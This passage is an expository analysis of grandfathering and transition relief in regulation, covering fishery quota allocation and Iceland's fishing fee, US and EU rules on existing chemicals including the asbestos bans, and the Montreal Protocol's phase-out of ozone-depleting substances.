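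To estimate how much this could matter, Costello and Grainger simulated a future quota market for the high seas, using satellite data on 4,898 vessels that fished there in 2018. In their formula, each boat fishes 30% harder for any given size of stock when fish sell at $1,500 a tonne and the reward is $500 a tonne. The stock shrinks as a result, so the fleet ends up catching less despite the extra effort.

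| High-seas simulation | Fish stock (million tonnes) | Yearly catch (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation, no quotas expected | 32 | 4.8 |
| No regulation yet, quotas by catch history expected | 17.6 | 3.4 |
| Best catch limit in force, any method of allocation | 51 | 4.6 |

The simulation separates the effect of the catch limit from the effect of expecting free quota, which studies of real fisheries cannot do. The catch limit raises the stock from 32 to 51 million tonnes however the regulator gives out the quota. The expectation of free quota nearly halves the stock beforehand, so recovery starts lower and takes longer. These are long-run levels, which the stock would not reach if the fleet had only a year or two of warning. The simulation also assumes that nobody in 2018 was already fishing to gain a future share of the quota.

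A regulator can remove the incentive to build up catch history by choosing qualifying years that ended before anyone expected quotas. Iceland based its first allocation on the three years before quotas began, but from 1985 to 1987 an owner could opt for limits on fishing effort instead of a quota, catch a lot under them, and have the vessel's share revised upwards. Iceland now normally uses the three most recent years when it adds a species to the system, so owners can predict which catches are likely to count. The European Union made the same mistake with carbon. It announced its permit market in 2001 and based the first free permits, issued in 2005, on emissions from 2001 to 2004.

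Older qualifying years avoid this problem but treat recent entrants harshly. When British Columbia introduced quotas for bottom trawlers in 1997, it counted catches from 1986 to 1989. Owners who had bought into the fishery since then were unhappy that later catches were ignored. Old records may also be missing, particularly in fisheries that did not require catch reports. Costello and Grainger doubt that regulators can still find a period in which no one expected quotas, since quota markets have become so common.

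They propose "reverse-grandfathering" instead, in which a boat receives more free quota the less it caught beforehand. With the right penalty per tonne, unregulated boats would behave as though the limit were already in force. But a boat can refuse the free quota, fish as much as it likes now and buy quota later. The most productive boats have the strongest reason to refuse, because they would have to give up the most fish. In the simulation the ideal penalty is $660 a tonne, and all 4,898 vessels would refuse if no fixed grant went with it.

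### Why the right is hard to take back

When the first quota holders sell, they take the windfall with them, and the buyers who replace them would bear the cost of reform. The economist Gordon Tullock called this the transitional gains trap. Suppose a quota earns its holder 100 a year more than the cost of fishing, including a normal return on the boat. At an interest rate of 5%, it will sell for about 2,000. The first holder, who paid nothing for it, takes the 2,000 and retires. The buyer borrows the money and pays 100 a year in interest, so he makes only an ordinary living. If the government then abolishes the quota, the buyer loses 2,000 and the retired fisherman loses nothing. An annual fee of 50 would instead halve the quota's value, and the buyer would lose 1,000.

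Some Icelandic figures suggest that much of the windfall left the industry. Vísir's *Fær þjóðin eðlilega rentu?*, an opinion piece on whether the nation gets a fair return on its fish, summarises a 2020 study of the industry's resource rent, the profit beyond normal costs and returns that comes from limited access to the fish. There was little rent at first, but from 2008 to 2017 it averaged about $380 million a year. Roughly 40% went to people who had sold their quota, another 40% to companies still fishing, and 20% to the state.

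Byrne, Oostdijk and colleagues (2024), in *The Transitional Gains Trap in Grandfathered Individual Transferable Quota Fisheries*, propose a way to measure how severe the trap is. Their indicator takes the total that holders have invested in quota, subtracts the windfall profits that offset it, and divides the result by the value of all quota. It runs from 0%, where holders as a group have no net investment to lose, to 100%, where they have paid for the full value of the quota. In Iceland, whose ITQ system they date to 1991, the indicator had reached 29% by 2016. They conclude that the trap was not a major constraint on reform there, though the result varies by species and depends on their assumptions. The national figure can also hide large individual losses, since a company that bought all its quota the previous year is fully exposed. Under some conditions the indicator falls over time,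 so waiting does not always make reform harder.

### The case for giving quota away

Anderson and colleagues argue that free allocation makes a fishery more valuable in the long run. They say fishermen create part of the resource rent by finding stocks, improving the product and working together, and do more of this if they can keep the proceeds. They therefore reject the common view that the rent is a gift of nature which the state can collect without affecting anything else.

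The formal argument concerns the cost of borrowing. A firm with wealth $W$ chooses how much to invest, $I$, in making its fishing more productive. It invests up to the point where

$$C_I(I, W) = F'(I)\,\frac{\pi_\varepsilon}{r}$$

The left side is the cost of a little more investment. On the right, $F'(I)$ is the productivity it adds, $\pi_\varepsilon$ is the yearly profit from each unit of productivity, and $r$ is the interest rate. Lenders charge poorer firms more, so $C_I$ is higher when $W$ is low. The winner of a competitive auction pays roughly what the quota is worth, which leaves it poorer than a firm that got the quota free, so it invests less. Anderson and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest for small firms that only fish, so an auction should favour large, diversified companies.

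They admit that they lack the data for a proper test, which would require similar fisheries with different methods of allocation. Their examples mostly show that secure rights encourage investment, but the rights would have been just as secure if the fishermen had paid for them. After New Zealand gave abalone divers quotas, the price of quota rose from about NZ$33,000 a tonne in 1988 to NZ$320,000 in 1993, and divers invested in specialised boats and abalone farming. In an Alaskan salmon fishery, a cooperative formed in 2002 reduced costs by using only about a quarter of its members' permits, and it lengthened the season by 48%. In both cases the fishermen had previously competed for an unallocated catch.

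The borrowing argument also weakens as quota is sold. A firm that buys quota from its first holder pays the full price, just as an auction winner does, and has just as little wealth left to invest. Free allocation helps the firms that received it for as long as they keep fishing, but it does nothing for their successors. In a fishery where much of the rent has gone to people who sold their quota and left, free allocation has partly financed their retirement.

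The political argument is stronger. Free quota gives fishermen a reason to accept a limit on their catch, and Lynham thinks some allocation by history is typically necessary to win their support. But allocation by history does not guarantee lasting agreement. Governments later revised 41% of the allocations that used it. They revised none of the 11 that used equal shares, but most of those were in fisheries where the boats already had similar catches, so there was less to argue about.

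### Auctions and quota that expires

Auctions have a worse record on this measure, with governments revising 25 of the 48 allocations that used them. But 19 of the 25 were in Estonia and Russia, which introduced auctions across several fisheries at once in 2001 and soon abandoned them, so the count largely reflects two national decisions. Estonia auctioned 10% of the catch and gave out the rest by history. Owners of bigger vessels could pay more, and quota became more concentrated, as Anderson and colleagues would predict. Industry pressure led the government to give up re-auctioning. In the Russian Far East, auctions brought in substantial revenue but left fishing firms with lower profits and more debt, and may have encouraged illegal fishing. Russia ended them in 2004.

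Chile combined auctions with an end date in four fisheries during the 1990s. Each share lasts ten years and shrinks by a tenth of its original size every year, and the government re-auctions the freed quota. This design largely avoids the transitional gains trap. If the quota in the earlier example earned 100 in its first year, 90 in its second and so on down to 10, a buyer would pay about 456 for it instead of 2,000. The buyer pays only for the years the quota lasts, so its end brings no unexpected loss, and newcomers can bid every year. By the time of Lynham's survey, Chile had not revised any of these four allocations, but it had not used auctions in later ones either. Lynham concludes that auctions seem to work only in newly developed fisheries, where there are few incumbents to object, and for species that do not migrate.

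The Faroe Islands auctioned part of the quota in their established fishing industry from 2016 to 2019. Bidders for one-year mackerel quota paid about 50%, 46%, 70% and 78% of the average price of landed fish in successive years, according to Vísir. In 2020 the islands returned to allocated quota with a fee. The prices show that some firms could pay substantial sums for access. They probably overstate what a whole fleet could pay permanently, because a firm that already owns a boat will bid for an extra tonne as long as the price leaves enough to cover fuel and wages. The transitional gains trap cannot explain why the auctions ended, because a buyer of one-year quota has no long-term investment for the government to destroy. Incumbents who expect free quota have a reason to oppose auctions even when nobody has paid for quota.

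### Iceland's higher fishing fee

A fee lets holders keep their quota but takes part of its yearly value. In March 2025 the Icelandic government proposed basing its fee on market prices for fish. The Reykjavík Grapevine's *Government Announces Changes to Fishing Fees* (2025) reports that the fee had raised 10 billion krónur the year before and that ministers expected 18 to 20 billion under the new rules. The industry association warned that jobs and fishing operations would leave the country. Municipalities and small operators also complained, and the government raised the exemption thresholds in a revised bill, according to Iceland Monitor's *Revised Fishing Fee Bill introduced in Parliament* (2025).

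Opponents then prolonged debate on the bill to over 162 hours, the longest since Iceland merged its two parliamentary chambers in 1991. It passed on July 14 by 34 votes to 23, according to The Reykjavík Grapevine's *Althingi in Recess Following Historic Filibustering* (2025). The industry association told Baird Maritime that parliament had not properly assessed the law's impact.

The act, Alþingi's *Lög um breytingu á lögum um veiðigjald, nr. 145/2018* (2025), took effect on November 1, 2025. It values cod and haddock at Icelandic fish-market prices, and herring, mackerel and blue whiting by reference to Norwegian ones. As transition relief, it sets the fee for these five species at 85% of the full rate in 2026, 95% in 2027 and the full rate after that. To protect small operators, it also permanently excuses 65% of the first 15 million krónur of a company's yearly fee on cod and haddock and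 45% of the next 55 million. A company with an assessed fee of 15 million pays 5.25 million, while one assessed at a billion pays 965.5 million. The allowance depends only on the size of the bill, so a company that bought its quota at full price in 2024 gets no more relief than one of the same size that received it free in 1984. The law therefore does not compensate the people caught in Tullock's trap.

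Vísir reports an estimated fee of 19.5 billion krónur for 2026, of which the state would collect 17.3 billion after allowances. Gunnarsson (2026), in *Veiðigjöldin lækkað en ekki hækkað á þessu ári*, quotes Guðmundur Kristjánsson, who runs the fishing company Brim, as saying in October 2026 that fees had fallen since the previous year, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate. Guðmundur also said that nobody dared to invest any longer because the formula was so unpredictable. Anderson and colleagues would expect this second point, but it comes from someone who pays the fee, and the law was then less than a year old. The act requires Iceland's regional development institute to report on how the fee has affected fishing towns by the end of 2027, before companies have to pay the full rate.

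## Chemicals already on the market under US law

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let chemicals already in commerce stay on sale and made it hard for the EPA to find out which of them were dangerous. Congress had no record of which industrial chemicals were safe when it passed the Act, whereas fishery regulators could check what each boat had landed before deciding how much to let it keep. Rothschild (2024) writes that the vast majority of industrial chemicals have never undergone safety testing.

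### Why untested chemicals stayed untested

A company that wanted to sell a new chemical had to notify the EPA first so that the agency could review it. About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when these reviews began in 1979, and companies could keep selling them without a review.

New chemicals did not face a very high barrier either. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that about 700 new chemicals entered commerce each year. According to GAO, the Act did not require companies to test these chemicals for toxicity, and companies generally did not do so voluntarily. The gap between the rules for old and new chemicals was therefore narrower than the gap for coal plants.

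Before the EPA could order tests on an existing chemical, it had to show that the chemical might be harmful, or that companies made a lot of it and people were exposed to it. For most chemicals, the best evidence of harm would have come from the tests themselves. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 old chemicals are harmful, and that evidence of this turns up by chance for five of them. The regulator can order tests on those five. The other 95 look just like the 900 harmless ones, so the exemption appears to be working well. (The same problem can arise with AI systems that escape assessment because they were sold before a cut-off date.)

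Companies also had a reason not to test their own products, because the Act required them to report evidence of substantial risk, which regulators might then use to restrict those products.

The EPA made slow progress under these rules. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) found that the agency had obtained complete test data for only six chemicals since 1976. A year later, GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1991) reported that the agency had received test results for 22 chemicals and assessed 13 of them. By the mid-2000s, GAO reported, the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the original 62,000 chemicals, or about 0.3%. It had also asked companies to provide data voluntarily on about 2,800 chemicals made or imported at a rate of at least a million pounds a year, but for more than 200 of these, the industry had not agreed to do so.

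### The 1989 asbestos ban

The EPA had ample evidence of the dangers of asbestos, a heat-resistant fibrous mineral that causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. The agency began work on a rule in 1979, and a panel reviewed over a hundred studies. In July 1989 the EPA banned most asbestos products in three stages, based on how toxic each product was and how soon substitutes would be available.

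| Stage | Examples | Manufacture and import end | Sale ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Roofing felt, floor tiles, clothing, any new use | August 1990 | August 1992 |
| 2 | Most brakes and other friction products | August 1993 | August 1994 |
| 3 | Replacement brakes, cement pipe | August 1996 | August 1997 |

Replacement brakes came last because older cars had brake systems designed around asbestos. The EPA estimated that the whole rule would save 148 to 202 lives and cost $450 million to $800 million.

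Asbestos companies and others challenged the rule, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck most of it down in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), before the second stage began. The decision depended on the Act's instruction to use the "least burdensome" requirements that would protect the public adequately. The court interpreted this to mean that the EPA had to consider progressively stricter measures, starting with mild ones such as warning labels, work out the costs and benefits of each, and show that none was adequate before it could impose a ban. The EPA had instead compared a ban only with the option of no further regulation. The five versions of the ban it considered differed only in their dates.

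The judges also objected to the cost of some parts of the ban. By the EPA's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each. The agency answered that it had counted only lives saved by the year 2000, and that lives saved later would justify the expense. The court refused to accept benefits that the EPA had chosen not to calculate. It pointed out that a twenty-year-old starting work at the time would still be at risk more than thirty years after the agency's analysis ended. This criticism implies that the EPA had understated the rule's benefits.

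The court's complaint about substitutes was stronger. Plastic pipe, one of the substitutes, also involved a known carcinogen, and there was credible evidence that asbestos-free brakes might cause more road deaths in cars not designed for them. The EPA had not properly studied either risk. The rule allowed waivers for uses where no substitute appeared in time, but the court said this could not make up for weak evidence, because a company seeking a waiver would have to prove its own case. The court struck down even the ban on asbestos brakes, although the judges thought it the best-supported part of the rule and it accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths the EPA hoped to prevent.

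In a further order in November 1991, the court in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. Environmental Protection Agency* explained that the EPA could still ban asbestos products that nobody was making or importing on July 12, 1989. Any product still in production on that date escaped the ban, which protected incumbent manufacturers. New uses of asbestos remained illegal.

Ten years of work had not been enough to justify a ban on asbestos, so bans on less-studied chemicals had poor prospects. Rothschild writes that the EPA never again tried to ban a chemical under the original Act.

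### The 2016 reform

Congress amended the Act in 2016, partly because of long-standing concern that the EPA could neither obtain enough information nor regulate dangerous chemicals (Yen and Bowers, 2021, *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*). The amended law removed the "least burdensome" test. The EPA now ignores cost when deciding whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. If the chemical does, the agency must restrict it so that the risk is no longer unreasonable, and it still considers cost when choosing the restriction. To help it evaluate a chemical, the agency can also order tests without first showing that the chemical may be harmful.

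The reform requires the EPA to keep at least 20 evaluations of high-priority existing chemicals under way and normally finish each within three years. At that minimum pace, evaluating just the 2,800 high-volume chemicals from the voluntary programme would take 420 years. The EPA finished its first ten evaluations, including one on asbestos, by January 2021. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the agency had missed most of its deadlines since the reform.

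### Different deadlines for different uses

By the time the EPA tried again to ban asbestos, US consumption of the raw mineral had fallen to less than 0.1% of its peak in the early 1970s. Only chlorine producers still imported it. They made chlorine by splitting salt water with electricity and used asbestos diaphragms to keep the products apart. Three companies ran eight such plants, which were 42 to 83 years old and accounted for about a third of US chlorine production capacity.

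Alternatives had existed for decades. Membrane cells date from the early 1970s, and work on asbestos-free diaphragms began in the mid-1980s. Converting all eight plants would cost $2.8 billion to $3.4 billion, which is reason enough to delay, so the exemption may not be why the plants are old, even though it appears to be. The agency also expected the companies to convert over the coming decades without a ban.

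EPA's final rule, *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024), took effect on May 28, 2024. It covers chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported or processed in the United States, and sets a separate compliance date for each use.

| Use | When it must end |
|---|---|
| Import of asbestos for chlorine plants | May 2024 |
| Supply of new asbestos brakes, oilfield brake blocks and vehicle gaskets | November 2024 |
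| Fitting new sheet gaskets in most chemical plants | May 2026 |
| Sheet gaskets for titanium dioxide and most nuclear processing | May 2029 |
| Diaphragms in chlorine plants | May 2029, or up to 2032 or 2036 for some plants |
| Sheet gaskets at the Savannah River nuclear site | End of 2037 |

The immediate import ban did the chlorine companies little harm because they had already stockpiled asbestos, but it capped the amount they could still use.

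The EPA's 2022 proposal gave the chlorine plants two years to stop using asbestos. Companies and local officials warned that this could leave towns short of chlorine for treating drinking water. The agency then extended the deadline to five years, with more time only for a company converting several plants to membranes. Such a company may run up to two asbestos plants until 2032 if it has stopped using asbestos in at least one other by 2029, and one until 2036 if it has stopped at all the rest by 2032. It must certify its progress at each step, so it loses the extra time if it does not convert. By contrast, an owner of an old coal plant could keep its exemption indefinitely by avoiding major changes.

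The rule also required companies that wanted more time to provide evidence. Olin, which had two asbestos plants, asked for seven years and submitted a short letter and a one-page slide. The EPA refused because Olin had not explained why it needed to keep installing asbestos diaphragms for two more years before starting to convert. OxyChem documented a shortage of specialised metals, equipment and engineers that would force it to convert three plants one after another, and the EPA gave it the twelve years it said it needed. The weakness of this approach is that the EPA based the longest deadline on a plan from OxyChem itself, which owned five of the eight plants.

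Some of the other differences are also justified. At Savannah River, substitute gaskets would wear out sooner, and workers would receive more radiation from replacing them more often. The EPA tied the site's deadline to an existing agreement to finish treating its liquid waste by the end of 2037.

The agency also let asbestos gaskets and brakes already in use stay in place until they wear out. Chemical plants and refineries may contain millions of old gaskets, and nobody can reliably tell which ones contain asbestos. Workers breathe in the fibres mainly when they remove or replace a gasket, so forcing every plant to replace its gaskets at once would not have made workers safer. This open-ended exemption is easier to defend than the one for coal plants, which pollute for as long as they run.

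The rule would almost certainly have failed the court's 1991 test. The EPA valued preventing the cancers it could count at only $3,000 to $6,000 a year. Its estimate for the chlorine industry ranged from a net saving of $1 million a year to a cost of $43 million, depending on the discount rate and the price of the plants' products. The health figure is low partly because it leaves out asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and several of the banned uses, and partly because little asbestos was left to ban.

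### The rule in court

Industry groups and health advocates both sued over the EPA's ban on chrysotile asbestos, and the new administration considered weakening it. Chemical Processing's *EPA Seeks Delay to Potentially Overturn Chrysotile Asbestos Ban* reports that in June 2025 the agency told the court it would spend about 30 months reconsidering the rule, including whether permanent workplace protections could replace a ban. The existing deadlines stayed in force. Three weeks later, the agency dropped the plan and said it would defend the rule, after what *Trump administration pulls back plan to rewrite asbestos ban* (Phillis and St. John, 2025) describes as an outcry from asbestos opponents.

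After Olin withdrew its case, the Fifth Circuit dismissed the remaining challenges on November 19, 2026, in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). None of the challengers had shown that the rule harmed them or their members in a way that entitled them to sue. The ban therefore stands, although the court did not decide whether it was lawful.

That question matters because two months earlier, on September 15, another panel of the same court had struck down the EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. According to National Law Review's *What's Next for the Future of TSCA*, the rule banned 40 uses and followed ten years of work, and the ruling was the first in which a federal court substantively interpreted the reformed provisions. The panel held that the agency had exceeded its authority and lacked sufficient evidence. National Law Review's *TSCA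 Upheaval* suggests that the ruling could disrupt chemical regulation as much as the 1991 decision did. If it does, existing chemicals will again be hard to restrict even after the EPA has evaluated them.

### Europe's deadlines for data

The European Union had a similar backlog. Its earlier law required companies to test chemicals first sold after September 1981, but not the roughly 100,000 already on the market. In 2007 the EU replaced that law with REACH, a regulation that applies the same rules to old and new chemicals. Anyone who makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply data on its hazards. Under the "no data, no market" principle, companies may not sell an unregistered substance.

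Companies received extra time for existing chemicals if they gave preliminary notice of them by December 2008. The extended deadline depended on how much of a chemical each company made or imported.

| Tonnes a year | Registration deadline |
|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | November 30, 2010 |
| 100 to 1,000 | May 31, 2013 |
| 1 to 100 | May 31, 2018 |

Substances known to cause cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm had to meet the 2010 deadline even at one tonne. A chemical that lacked data could stay on the market in the United States, but under REACH it would eventually have to come off. REACH therefore gave companies a reason to produce the evidence themselves, and the regulator did not have to prove a risk first.

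By the final REACH deadline, companies had registered about 21,500 substances. By the mid-2000s, the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 existing chemicals. That figure is a fairer comparison than the ten evaluations the EPA had finished by January 2021, because each evaluation was a government judgement about risk, while a REACH registration is a file that a company compiles about its own product.

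Many of the European files were incomplete. Companies could leave out a test if they argued that results for a similar substance were good enough, and these arguments were often weak. German federal agencies examined files for the chemicals sold in the largest amounts and judged about a third of the files non-compliant. A company could usually keep selling a substance while the European agency pursued the missing data, so some chemicals formally met the deadline but remained partly untested. The agency originally had to check at least 5% of the files in each tonnage band, and the EU raised this minimum to 20% in 2020.

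## The phase-out of ozone-depleting substances

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, insulating foam and cleaning solvents. They drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light, a cause of skin cancer and cataracts. Governments agreed to restrict CFCs in the Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987 and in force from January 1989. Like the 2024 asbestos rule, the Protocol has different end dates for different substances and uses. Its members can also bring those dates forward without negotiating a new treaty, and they have done so several times.

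### How the treaty works

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer (1987)* limits how much each country produces and consumes. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports. Each tonne counts in proportion to the ozone it can destroy, so a tonne of halon-1301, a fire-extinguishing gas, counts as much as ten tonnes of CFC-11. Companies can switch between chemicals in the same group as long as the weighted total stays within the limit.

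For CFCs and halons, a developed country's baseline is its 1986 level. That year was over before governments signed the treaty, so nobody could produce more to earn a higher limit. *EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting Chemicals and Legal Issues* (Hembra 1989), a statement to the Senate from Congress's audit office, reported that US production of the two main CFCs rose by 11.0% and 14.3% in 1987. Returning to 1986 levels meant cuts of about 10% and 12.5%. As an exception, a country could add an unfinished factory's output to its baseline if the factory was under construction or contracted before the signing, national legislation already provided for it, and it was complete by the end of 1990.

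The limits apply only to newly made chemicals. Owners can keep using old refrigerators and refill them with recycled or stockpiled CFCs. Like the exemption for old coal plants, this exemption for equipment is open-ended, but the gas it needs becomes scarcer and more expensive every year.

The Montreal Protocol also required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exporting to them from 1993. It extended the import restrictions to products that contain CFCs. A country that stayed out therefore could not expect to take over the business members were giving up.

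Members can tighten a schedule by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others voting. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice. Adding a new chemical to the treaty requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that accept it.

### From a half cut to a full phase-out

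The 1987 agreement would only have halved CFC consumption. In March 1988, according to a Clinton White House account, an international scientific panel reported significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes as well as the poles, and presented the strongest evidence yet that CFCs and halons were the cause. In May 1989, representatives of about 80 countries meeting in Helsinki called for a complete phase-out by 2000, and countries meeting in London made that binding the next year. President George H. W. Bush announced in February 1992 that the United States would move faster than the treaty required. That November, countries meeting in Copenhagen moved the deadline up to 1996.

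| Schedule for developed countries | Yearly CFC consumption allowed, as a share of 1986 |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 100% from July 1989, 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 100% from July 1989, 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 100% from July 1989, 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |

Parties to the Montreal Protocol can still permit uses they agree are essential. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances (2018)* credits the Protocol with halting 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals.

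### Ten more years for developing countries

A developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons per person a year could delay its cuts by ten years. Its consumption could grow in the meantime, but not beyond 0.3 kilograms per person. These countries followed the London schedule ten years late. They froze CFC production in 1999, halved it in 2005, cut it by 85% in 2007 and ended it in 2010 (Pasfield and Paeffgen, 2013, *How to Enforce a Carbon Tax*).

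Developing countries' baseline for CFCs was their average annual consumption from 1995 to 1997, with a ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person. Those years came long after the treaty was signed, so countries had an incentive to raise their consumption during them, as Costello and Grainger describe in fisheries. A country that raised its average by 1,000 tonnes while staying under the ceiling would gain the right to consume about 7,000 additional tonnes between 1999 and 2010. The ceiling limited this gain, since a country of 50 million people could not claim a baseline above 15,000 tonnes, however much it used.

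The London meeting also set up a fund, paid for by richer countries, to help developing countries pay to switch by their later deadline. The treaty acknowledges that their ability to comply depends on this money and on access to new technology. A country that cannot meet a limit because the help is inadequate can notify the other members, who then cannot begin non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the case.

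### DuPont and the substitutes

In 1975 DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, promised to stop making CFCs if they proved a threat to health. For the next decade it argued that nobody had shown that they were. DuPont explained in a position statement that it had expected ozone loss to be gradual and the science to be settled fairly quickly, so there seemed to be time for research before any harm occurred. *Du Pont*, a case study by the campaign group Greenpeace, quotes a letter of March 4, 1988, in which the company's chairman told senators that the evidence did not yet call for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". Later that month, after the scientific panel had reported, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

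*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont's economic interests helped shape the Montreal Protocol, along with the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of domestic regulation. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and international regulation offered DuPont and a few other producers new and potentially more profitable markets in substitutes. The chairman's letter shows that DuPont was still resisting deep cuts six months after the treaty was signed. This is compatible with Maxwell and Briscoe's argument if DuPont wanted regulation that created a market for substitutes but gave the company time to develop them.

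The substitutes did need time, since the full set of toxicity tests included lifetime-exposure studies that took three to four years. Hembra reported that DuPont had spent more than $30 million on alternatives in 1988 and planned commercial production of three of them. Its British rival ICI was spending about $83 million and planned an American plant for 1992. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* described replacements DuPont was already selling for foam packaging and cleaning electronic circuits. The company warned that if other substitutes were late, people might have to redesign airtight buildings to let in a breeze. In 1991, DuPont introduced its first hydrofluorocarbon (HFC) refrigerants, which contain no chlorine and do not destroy ozone. By the end of 1994 it was making eight blends, according to ACHR News' *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants*.

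American law on existing chemicals also made it easier to bring the substitutes to market. Most of the candidates, including HFC-134a, were already on the EPA's list of existing chemicals, so they needed no safety review, even though some had never been sold. The audit office urged the EPA to require notice before companies put these chemicals to significant new uses, but in 1989 the agency was still deciding whether to require it.

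CFCs did not become entrenched. The original treaty would have let developed countries keep making them at half the 1986 level, but the tightened schedule ended almost all of that production by 1996. DuPont kept a strong position in refrigerants, but this is weak evidence that transition relief entrenched the company. A company with the right laboratories and patents would have had an advantage in substitutes even after an immediate ban. Relief could, however, have given DuPont extra profit on CFCs during the phase-out.

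### The windfall and the American tax

In August 1988 the EPA issued free, tradable allowances to the companies that had made or imported CFCs in 1986, in proportion to their past activity. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty* reported that the agency estimated these companies could make an extra $7.2 billion as shrinking supply raised prices. DuPont replied that it expected no windfall and that a fee would only slow the development of alternatives. The EPA feared that scarcity profits on CFCs would instead give producers a reason to delay the substitutes.

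The EPA had considered auctioning the allowances or charging a fee for them. It chose free allocation because this was simple to run and clearly legal, but admitted that free allocation could concentrate market power in a few companies. The audit office warned that if an auction replaced the allowances and a court then struck it down, the United States might miss its treaty limits. It advised leaving any charge to Congress.

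In 1989 Congress passed a tax on ozone-depleting chemicals, which took effect on January 1, 1990. Pasfield and Paeffgen describe its purpose as speeding up the switch to alternatives, but it also reduced the windfall. Suppose a pound of CFC costs $c$ to make, and with supply limited to $\bar{Q}$ buyers will pay $p(\bar{Q})$ for the last pound. With a tax of $t$ per pound, an allowance to make one pound is worth

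$$v = \max\{\,p(\bar{Q}) - c - t,\; 0\,\}$$

If a pound costs $0.70 to make and scarcity pushes its price to $2.50, an untaxed allowance is worth $1.80. The first tax rate, $1.37, would reduce that to $0.43. At the 1993 rate of $3.35, the allowance would be worthless. Making a pound and paying the tax would cost $4.05, more than the $2.50 price, so companies would produce less than their allowances permitted.

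The costs and prices in this example are invented, but the actual tax was large. ILSR, a research group, puts the first rate at about twice the product's price at the time. Hoerner, a specialist in environmental taxes, concludes that the tax helped to cut production well below the treaty's limits. If so, many allowances went unused and probably had little scarcity value left. Companies may also have stopped using CFCs early because they knew the end date was coming, so the tax may not explain the whole reduction.

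Boroshok's *Environmental Excise Taxes, Focusing on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals, 1993* reports that the federal excise tax on these chemicals raised $580 million in 1992 and $757 million in 1993. The money went to general government spending. Congress also avoided the usual rush to buy before a new rule takes effect. When the rate for CFC-11 rose from $1.67 to $3.35 per pound on January 1, 1993, dealers had to pay the $1.68 difference on every pound they held in stock that day, so buying early saved them nothing.

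The tax also included transition relief. The rate was meant to rise with a chemical's power to destroy ozone, which would have made it $33.50 a pound for halon-1301 in 1993, but the actual rate was about $0.25. Congress also set lower rates for CFCs used in asthma inhalers and to sterilise medical instruments.

The tax helped raise CFC prices in the United States, while the grace period let developing countries continue legal production. Each policy may have been sensible, but together they made smuggling profitable. According to Pasfield and Paeffgen, illegal CFCs were second only to cocaine among goods smuggled through Miami in the mid-1990s. Neither the EPA nor the customs service was at first prepared to police this trade. The EPA carefully checked companies that held allowances but was largely unaware of importers that had none. The customs service knew who was importing CFCs but not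 that the law restricted them.

### Where relief lasted longest

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) were meant to be temporary replacements for CFCs. They break down sooner, and the most common one, HCFC-22, has about 5% of the ozone-destroying power of CFC-12. From 1996, the treaty capped each developed country's HCFC consumption at its 1989 level plus 2.8% of its 1989 CFC consumption, with both weighted by how much ozone they destroy. The cap was generous, since the CFC component alone allowed 56 tonnes of HCFC-22 for every 100 tonnes of CFC-12 a country had used in 1989.

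Developed countries had to reduce consumption to 65% of this cap in 2004, 25% in 2010 and 10% in 2015, and to end it in 2020. Until 2030 they may still use up to 0.5% of the cap for a few purposes, mainly to service cooling and fire-protection equipment that already existed on January 1, 2020. The exemption for old equipment has a maximum size and an end date, unlike the treatment of old coal plants.

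Methyl bromide, a fumigant that farmers use to kill pests in soil before planting, was harder to end. Developed countries had to freeze consumption at its 1991 level in 1995, cut it to 30% of that level by 2003 and end it in 2005, except for "critical uses" that the treaty's members approved. The treaty sets no maximum quantity or end date for these uses. For 2005 the members approved about 9,550 tonnes for the United States, or about 37% of its baseline. This was more than the 30% limit of the year before, although part of it had to come from existing stocks.

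Growers' exemption for methyl bromide still shrank. Approvals for the United States fell to about 3,200 tonnes for 2010 and 235 tonnes for 2016, the last year for which it requested an exemption. Growers had to show that they had no feasible alternative, and members had to approve a quantity for each year, so the exemption lapsed unless it was renewed. Methyl bromide used for quarantine and for treating goods before shipment does not count towards the limits. Nobody has to justify a quantity for those uses, and they have no end date.

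A few small uses of CFCs also remain. The treaty's members allow CFCs as processing aids where no substitute exists, and DuPont says it still makes one product with its remaining stock and reclaimed CFCs.

The largest known violation involved CFC-11 and was unrelated to any exemption. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Later measurements traced around half of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. Because members report their own production, those reports alone would not have revealed the problem. Monitoring stations detected it because CFC-11 stays in the air for decades and has no natural source.

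### The replacement that needed its own phase-down

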